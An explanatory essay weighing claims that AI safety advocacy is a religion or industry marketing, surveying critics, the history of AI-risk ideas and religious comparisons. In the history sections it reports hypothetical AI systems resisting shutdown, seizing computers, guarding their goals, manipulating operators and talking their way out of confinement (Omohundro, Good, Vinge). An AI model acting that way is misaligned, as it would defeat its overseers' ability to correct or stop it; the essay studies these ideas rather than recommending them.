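# Is AI safety advocacy a religion, or marketing for AI companies? The claims and the evidence

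## What do the critics claim, and who makes the claim?

AI safety advocacy is the research funding, public argument and lobbying meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. For years critics have said that this concern works like a religion and that it serves as marketing for the companies building AI.

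In September 2026 both charges entered national politics in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on keeping AI's aims in line with people's, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Several chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. On 14 September President Donald Trump responded by calling the whole fear a hoax. Two days later the writer Richard Seymour made a very different criticism, arguing in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, that the warnings are good for business.

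### The people and the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known in the field as the frontier companies, build most of the strongest AI systems. Some AI safety advocates work at those companies. Others are academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The advocates worry that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction.

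Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Malaria and the treatment of farm animals were typical early causes. Part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and its donors became a main source of money for AI safety. In a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum, 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32.

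The rationalists are the community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and in 2025 published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the institute's president. Rationalists, effective altruists and frontier-company staff overlap a good deal, but a member of one group does not necessarily belong to another. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that *Time* magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, yet neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

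### The versions of each claim

People who call AI safety a religion mean different things. Some mean its beliefs that the world will soon end, that a paradise may follow, and that a few people saw the end coming. Some mean its social form, with founders, canonical texts, tithes and pressure on doubters. Others mean its psychological function, because a grand cause can give purpose and company to people who have no church. One of these comparisons can hold without the others. For example, a group may revere its founders but base its opinions about AI on ordinary evidence, and an engineer may expect the apocalypse without belonging to any group.

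The marketing claim is an argument about who benefits. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the dispute between researchers of AI's present harms and researchers of its future dangers. They also list what technology companies gain from talk of extinction: it makes their product sound powerful, encourages investment, adds prestige to their job offers, gives executives a leading voice on regulation, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. These gains come about in different ways, and each needs different evidence to establish it.

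Critics who call the warnings hype say that describing a product as dangerous advertises its power to buyers, investors and recruits. An executive may give such a warning in order to sell, but a sincere warning could sell just as well. If the executive is sincere, the criticism applies only to the warning's effect, not to the motive.

The distraction version of the criticism is that talk of future catastrophe distracts the public and lawmakers from harms AI does now. A company might do this deliberately, but a sincere professor might also do it unintentionally by giving a gripping interview.

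In the capture version of the claim, established companies use fear to win rules that favour them, which economists call regulatory capture. Deliberate capture would mean lobbying for a licence that rivals cannot afford. Safety rules can also favour large companies without such lobbying, because a rule that advocates drafted in good faith may still cost a small firm more relative to its size.

The founding version is the historical claim that the safety movement supplied the ideas, money and people with which the leading AI companies began. Almost nobody says that the movement set out to enrich those companies, so the claim is nearly always about the movement's effect. It is uncomfortable for the movement because its members wanted to make AI safer and may have sped up its development.

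Bristow and colleagues argue that well-meaning academics and charities can promote corporate interests without intending to. Critics often shift, though, from claiming that advocacy has this effect to claiming that advocates intend it. A defender who replies that the advocates are sincere has answered only the claim about intent.

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics who do this accept the seller's account of what a product can do, but call it dangerous instead of wonderful, without checking whether it works. Vice devoted a podcast episode to criti-hype and AI doom, and admitted that its own technology desk was fond of the genre. The term fits only where claims about a technology's power are exaggerated, so anyone who applies it to AI has already taken a side on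 how capable AI is or will become.

### Critics on the left and in AI ethics

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender set out the distraction version in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They contrast these with the 2023 statement in which hundreds of industry leaders and researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that corporate labs back up such statements with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their argument relies partly on a low estimate of language models, which they compared to enormous Magic 8 Balls.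 That comparison is harder to defend now that AI agents have hacked outside companies. But the distraction version doesn't depend on it, since a real future danger could also crowd out present harms.

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded Hanna's institute, objects to the movement's intellectual origins. She and the philosopher Émile Torres trace them through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Their argument is more relevant to the religion claim than to the marketing claim.

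Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings on smoking. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new method, which is to point to a catastrophe that has not happened yet, which makes the documented harms look small. As evidence, Kayser-Bril gives a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September, the president of the European Commission,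 Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's extinction warning, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that alone could have changed what officials worried about. Kayser-Bril is guessing about intent, and more or less admits it. He first raises the possibility that chief executives met in secret, then settles on the likelier explanation that they noticed the narrative's power and pushed ahead. The comparison with other industries could support either view. Tobacco firms and the nuclear industry played down their dangers. If no earlier business ever advertised its own capacity to end civilisation, AI companies may have discovered a marketing trick that everyone else had missed, or their warnings may not be marketing.

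Seymour's Jacobin essay is more careful about motive. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He asks why anyone would keep building a machine with a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, and answers that "the risk is the justification", because if conscientious people do not build it, worse people will. On this reading, the danger becomes a reason to invest in the companies that warn of it. This is the effect form of the hype version. Seymour also touches on the founding version, noting that such fears were part of the case for starting OpenAI in 2015.

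Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. She adds that it arrived just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. On the suspicion that this talk is hype, she refers readers to a podcast discussion with Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a long-standing critic of the industry. Lennard also calls the executives' stories "millenarian", after movements that expect a sudden transformation of the world, so her article includes both the religion claim and the marketing claim.

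Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else by exploiting old tales of intelligent machines and the myth of the lone technical genius. He says this worked so well that the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves", which shifts his charge from intent to self-deception. Two of the people he names as spreading the warning, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, fit his thesis awkwardly because neither was selling AI.

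The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, coined "doom trolling" for publicity in which a company predicts terrible consequences from its own product. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and devote everything to stopping the others, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This omits the companies' stated position, that they believe the danger and expect it to grow if they alone withdraw. Newport mocks that reasoning in the Ford example but does not refute it. His demand that companies answer for their conduct as well as their sincerity is stronger.

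Writers on the left disagree about this. Eight days before it published Seymour's piece, Jacobin ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risks from AI as real and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. David Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Nine days later, in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026), he attacked the movement best known for that fear, for excesses he considered far worse than its doomsaying. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the technology elite took up effective altruism because it justified their wealth. A critic of the movement can still think AI is dangerous, as Futrelle does.

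### Investors and officials

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote the fullest version of the case from the right, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He told a podcast that he published it in June 2023 because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay borrows its distinction between Baptists and bootleggers from the economics of regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, Andreessen says, the Baptists are true believers in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers, who he says usually win, are chief executives who would earn more if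 regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and free, open-source software.

Andreessen's capture version can therefore hold even if every advocate is sincere, as long as others can use them. He also thinks some believers exaggerate the danger of their work to claim credit for its importance, which is the hype version with vanity as the motive instead of profit. Others, he says, are paid to be afraid. He writes that the whole movement has become a cult, and supports this by inserting AI phrase by phrase into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism. The fit is loose in places. For example, the definition has a "new, purified world" after the disaster, but Andreessen substitutes "AI bans", which would leave the world much as it is now. His scrutiny of motives applies to him too, since he is a venture capitalist who backs start-ups and stands to lose from the rules he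 opposes. But he concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough, and that one must consider their arguments on the merits.

Three years later, officials made similar claims. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Trump likened the warnings to the Russia investigation, his own impeachments and warnings about climate change, in posts that the news agency AFP covered in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Trump considered himself a sufficient guardrail.

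The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary Emil Michael traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Within ten days a memo by a Trump political adviser was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cultish collective that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and names Amodei among the people who built its network. He uses the religion claim as campaign material and overstates Amodei's role, since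 Ord and MacAskill founded the movement.

Nolan and Forlini attribute the campaign to the administration's fear of losing ground to China and of a fall in the stock market. They suggest that it may have backfired, citing a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll cannot show that the campaign raised that number, but it does show that the word "hoax" had not persuaded most Americans.

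### Where the critics contradict each other

Hanna, Bender, Kayser-Bril and Seymour say that AI companies gain from the fear of AI. Trump says the fear is part of a conspiracy against AI and its data centres, and he has asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Anyone who claims the fear is hype needs to answer that question. Brian Merchant, a critic of big technology companies, is sure that AI will not exterminate anyone, but in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) he expects the idea that it might do so to help the movement against those companies.

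Part of the contradiction goes away when a critic specifies which companies gain. A licensing law could shrink the AI industry and still help its largest members. A slowdown would hurt a chip seller such as Nvidia, whose chief executive has been promoting a more optimistic message. Sacks seems to have something like this in mind when he links the alarm to competition from open-source AI. But the hype claim, as Seymour puts it, is about investment in the technology as a whole, and some evidence from September 2026 counts against it. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings, and Curi and Caputo report that the attacks on Amodei worried investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

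The socialist Seymour and the venture capitalist Andreessen both dispute the danger itself. Seymour writes that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat, and Andreessen writes that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument is separate from the charges that AI safety advocacy is a religion or marketing, since a warning can be true even if it comes from a cult or makes money for the people who give it.

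The charges have consequences that can be checked, but none of the observations below would establish intent. To establish that, we would want private messages in which executives dismiss their own public warnings, or a pattern of warnings that stop whenever they start to cost the companies money.

| Version | What we should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Religion: beliefs | Predictions of doom or salvation that survive any evidence | Advocates change their estimates when the evidence changes |
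| Religion: social form | Revered founders, canonical texts, penalties for dissent | Open disagreement at little social cost |
| Religion: psychological function | People join and stay for purpose and belonging | Many believers have no tie to the community, or find only distress in the belief |
| Marketing: hype | Investment, sales or job applications rise because of warnings | Warnings drive away investors, customers or recruits |
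| Marketing: distraction | Attention and laws on present harms shrink as talk of extinction grows | Both kinds of concern grow together |
| Marketing: capture | Large companies back the advocates' rules, and small rivals bear the cost | Large companies fight those rules, or the rules spare small firms |
| Marketing: founding | The movement's ideas, money and people were essential when the companies began | Other backers would have built much the same companies at about the same time |

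## Where did the fear of uncontrolled AI come from?

Long before any company sold AI, people feared that machines would escape human control. Critics such as Philip Ball say that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, so it matters who told that story first, who employed them and whether they had anything to sell.

### Warnings before there was an AI industry

Samuel Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer with no machines to sell when he published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Writing as "Cellarius", he described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants had. He argued that people keep and improve the useful machines, so human convenience shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors"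 and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would need us to feed and repair them, but he ended by demanding the destruction of every machine on earth. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since in the same letter he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". He later used the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon*.

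Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, told radio listeners to expect machines to take control at some stage, as they do in Butler's *Erewhon*. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), his talk for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester, argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. Turing had a commercial connection of a sort. He worked at the University of Manchester, and he wrote the programming manual when the engineering firm Ferranti had just begun selling a version of the university's computer. But his talk didn't promote the computer, and the takeover he described was far beyond anything Ferranti could deliver.

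Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He gave the example of an IBM draughts program that could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

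Wiener saw two dangers in such machines. The first was that by the time people understand what a fast machine is doing, it may be too late to stop it. The second was that a machine pursues the goal it has, which may not be the goal its owner meant. A bottle factory instructed to maximise production could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wants. A machine that learned to fight from war games could win by the game's rules at the cost of losing the country, if those rules did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now call this the alignment problem. His argument is the most durable of the early ones because it doesn't require a machine to be malicious, conscious or even more intelligent than people overall.

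Wiener also had no product to sell. After the Second World War, he publicly refused to help with work on guided missiles. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines.

Fiction writers did sell stories about uncontrolled AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, listed early examples in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which he posted as lukeprog. They include Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy humanity, and Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to keep people from harm lobotomise anyone who resists. When a reader asked what the exercise was for, Muehlhauser said that knowing how many people had contributed could reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

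### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician who broke German codes alongside Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway machine improvement. In a 1959 technical report for IBM, he wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a possible way to get there. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of an infant Newton would cost only slightly more than the baby. People could then educate the artificial Newton, explain to it how it worked, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. He guessed the date would be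 1978.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
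4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument has gaps, which the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) points out that the argument assumes we can compare intelligence between very different systems and that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. Under those conditions, Chalmers thought superintelligence was likely within centuries, though he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

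Another philosopher disputes step 4. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their progress would keep accelerating. In most fields, researchers find the easy ideas first, and each later advance takes more work. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity doubled about every two years, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more money and labour. Rapid growth also tends to level off. World population growth has slowed since a famous 1960 model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

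Thorstad shows that an explosion does not follow from step 3 alone. One could still happen, because artificial researchers might multiply much faster than human ones and so supply the extra labour. His objection concerns the speed of the change, but a machine with the wrong goals, which is what worried Wiener, could do great damage without an explosion.

Good's 1965 paper argued for building the machine. It begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary filmmaker James Barrat notes that people who quote Good usually leave out this sentence and the condition about docility. Barrat thinks Good hoped that machines would save humanity from dangers such as the nuclear arms race, as they had helped to defeat Germany (*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*).

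Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper came out, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He had written it earlier. In a note that the blog flyingpenguin reprints in *Good 1964*, he thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the American government. IBM, which published his 1959 report, sold computers, but a technical paper that mentions the extermination of the human race is unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

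He became gloomier with age. By 1970 he was warning that people could not simply switch off an ultraintelligent machine, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. By 1998 he was far too old for such warnings to advance his career. In an autobiographical fragment from that year, quoted in the New Statesman (2023), he suspected that "survival" in his famous opening should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

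### A novelist and a computer executive

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the runaway its popular name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond that point, and he listed human extinction among the possible results.

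Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own argument. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confining it would not work for long, because it would be like a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over the years, such a prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. A legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built one first. Richard Seymour finds much the same reasoning in AI companies today, but Vinge was a working novelist with no AI to sell when he set it out.

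Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large maker of computers and software, when *Wired* published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in April 2000. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require rare materials or huge factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research altogether. He added that if he came to believe his own software work made the world more dangerous, he would have a moral obligation to stop. Of all the early authors, Joy best fits the hype version of the marketing claim because he had a large stake in the computer business, although he was asking that business to do less.

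### The extropians and the Singularity Institute

Until the 1990s these warnings came from individuals, most of whom worked mainly on other things. Then a group called the extropians formed on the internet. They were transhumanists, people who think that technology can and should carry humanity beyond its present biological limits. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan finds echoes of Christian theology in such hopes. The extropians' mailing list began in 1991, and Muehlhauser credits it with many ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI developer Ben Goertzel later published.

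Most extropians looked forward to superintelligence, and the young Yudkowsky was impatient for it. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, he reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once machines do that work, the first doubling still takes two years, but the machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so on paper speed becomes infinite by then, though physical limits would stop it sooner. He predicted a singularity by 2021 and later disowned both the date and the argument.

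In 2000, aged 20, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The charity, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to build a self-improving AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that a mind far cleverer than ours would also see more clearly what is right, so the sooner it arrived, the better. By his later account on LessWrong, he changed his mind after trying to plan for the possibility that this was false. If no moral truth compels every intelligent mind, a machine will pursue whatever goals its makers give it, so they will need to get those goals right. He published a long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. Over the next few years he came to think that his original plan could have destroyed the world.

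The institute started by promoting superintelligence and turned against rushing to build it when its founder became frightened. This history counts against the claim that its warnings began as promotion. However, the institute lived on donations, so its staff had an interest in persuading donors that the problem was real and that they were the right people to work on it.

Bostrom made this an academic subject. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2002 paper gave existential risk its usual definition, which Bostrom (2009) repeats. The 2002 paper listed a badly programmed superintelligence alongside other risks such as nuclear war and engineered disease.

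Two papers followed in 2003. One introduced a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but the machine is much more capable. The other paper, *Astronomical Waste*, was about the enormous number of people who might live if humanity spread through space. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying that expansion by more than ten million years. Longtermists still rely on such arguments, so they care much more about whether superintelligence is safe than about how soon it comes.

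In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how a machine with a harmless goal could become dangerous. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would have a reason to resist being turned off, because it could not win while off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers, by breaking into other people's machines if necessary, because they would help it play better. And it would protect its goal from alteration, because it would win fewer games if it no longer aimed to win. Omohundro argued that almost any goal leads to these same intermediate aims unless the designers take care to prevent it. He had some business interest in the field, since he ran Self-Aware Systems, a small research firm that worked on self-improving AI.

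Bostrom combined this with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which, as Armstrong explains in *General Purpose Intelligence*, holds that an artificial agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. If that is right, Yudkowsky's early hope fails, because a brilliant machine could still have making paperclips as its only goal. The two ideas became central to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. He then headed a research institute at Oxford and had no product to sell except the book. The book's weakest part may be its arithmetic for the intelligence explosion. Thorstad describes a model in it under which machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months.

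### Into the mainstream

In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics had largely ignored Good's argument and left it to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought it into journals and newspapers. The journal *Futures* reviewed the book under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). Goertzel, by then chairman of the AI company Novamente, was less welcoming. In an essay also called *Superintelligence*, he took Bostrom to want heavy regulation and perhaps to confine advanced AI to a few government-approved researchers (Goertzel, 2015). Such rules could have shut out small firms like his, a complaint Marc Andreessen made eight years later.

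Famous people took up the warning. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer on LessWrong, lists among them Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley. It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". By this time, the people who worried about AI knew the people who were starting AI companies, and some did both. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom counted it as a success that some technical people, funders and influential figures in AI now took the problem seriously.

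In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for such research. The letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls", which made it easy to sign. The founders of DeepMind signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and has long dismissed the fear of extinction.

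The same charity's letter of March 2023 asked for much more. Published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, it called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and on governments to force them if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal. Musk also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a pause for everyone else would have given him time to catch up, so it is reasonable to suspect him of a commercial motive. It is harder to suspect Bengio, Russell or most of the other signatories of one, because they had no laboratory trying to catch up.

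Two months later the heads of the three frontier companies did sign a warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement that Hanna and Bender object to. The first five signatories listed are two academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Among the several hundred names, university staff appear to outnumber company staff, but many employees of the three companies also signed, so the statement was not purely the industry's, nor was it independent of the industry.

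The chief executives did not sign the letter calling for a pause in their work, and later signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. A cynic would expect this, but an executive who sincerely feared extinction might have done the same if they thought less careful rivals would ignore a pause.

AI companies did not invent the fear of uncontrolled AI. Butler, Turing and Wiener all described machines escaping human control, and Good described the intelligence explosion, decades before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. But companies can adopt an old idea because it has become useful to them, as tobacco companies did with the call for more research.

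## In what ways do beliefs about AI extinction resemble religious ones?

Scholars of religion compared books about artificial intelligence with the Book of Revelation more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. They mostly studied people who hoped that machines would make them immortal. Critics now apply the comparison to people who fear that machines will kill everyone, and it fits them less well.

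### Heaven in a computer

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the fullest comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found the same elements in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He returned to the subject in a book of the same name (Geraci, 2010). A later summary, Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), lists another element first, the belief that the universe divides into mind and body.

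Ancient texts such as Revelation and the Jewish book 4 Ezra promise that God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) shows that Moravec and Kurzweil tell a closely similar story, in which evolution takes the place of God and the enemy is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. Kurzweil believes that technology improves exponentially, under a "Law of Accelerating Returns", and that machines are therefore bound to overtake people. In this story, people will then copy their minds into the machines and live for ever as software. With enough computing power, they will also simulate the dead so exactly that, on this view, the dead live again. Moravec and Kurzweil regard all this as inevitable and good.

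The wish to escape death is so common that the likeness might be a coincidence. Geraci contrasts the United States with Japan, whose indigenous religion, Shinto, allows sacred power to dwell in man-made things as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories introduced their first robots, and a Japanese engineer whom Geraci quotes explains that people there see a machine as "a friend or partner". The two countries differ in both their religious background and their idea of what robots are for. They also differ in many other ways, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it makes it more plausible that Christianity shaped the American version.

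In Moravec's future, people leave their bodies behind and begin a better life, whereas people who warn of extinction, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, predict that the machine kills everyone. Their prediction lacks the hopeful half of Geraci's pattern, though that half may survive in what they hope would happen if people solved the problem first. Yudkowsky told Sigal Samuel of Vox, for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, that there is "nothing else our species can bet on" if it is to colonise the galaxies. Norbert Wiener, by contrast, warned about machines with the wrong purpose but didn't promise a paradise if people built the right one.

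### Roko's basilisk

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who fear AI as well as people who place their hopes in it. As Geraci and Robinson summarise her work, she finds anxiety at the root of both attitudes. One of her examples is a thought experiment that a LessWrong member called Roko posted in 2010. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A future superintelligence might end suffering and death, so every day of delay in building it would cost lives.
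2. Such a machine would want people in the past to have worked harder to build it.
3. It could not change the past, but people in the past could try to predict its behaviour. If they expected it to punish anyone who knew about it and did not help, they would have a reason to help.
4. The machine would therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of the person for ever.
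5. The threat works only on people who have heard of it, so reading the argument puts the reader in danger.

The last point gave the thought experiment its name, after a mythical serpent that kills with a glance. The argument is weak because nobody's past behaviour can change once the machine exists, so torture would gain it nothing unless it had somehow committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat. A different future machine might just as easily punish the people who did help. The argument still upset some readers. Yudkowsky banned the subject from the forum, saying that the post had done psychological harm and that he hoped its reasoning was false.

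In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler considers how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments. The most obvious is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, which holds that believing in God is prudent even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Singler treats the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular, and notes that this community openly derides religion.

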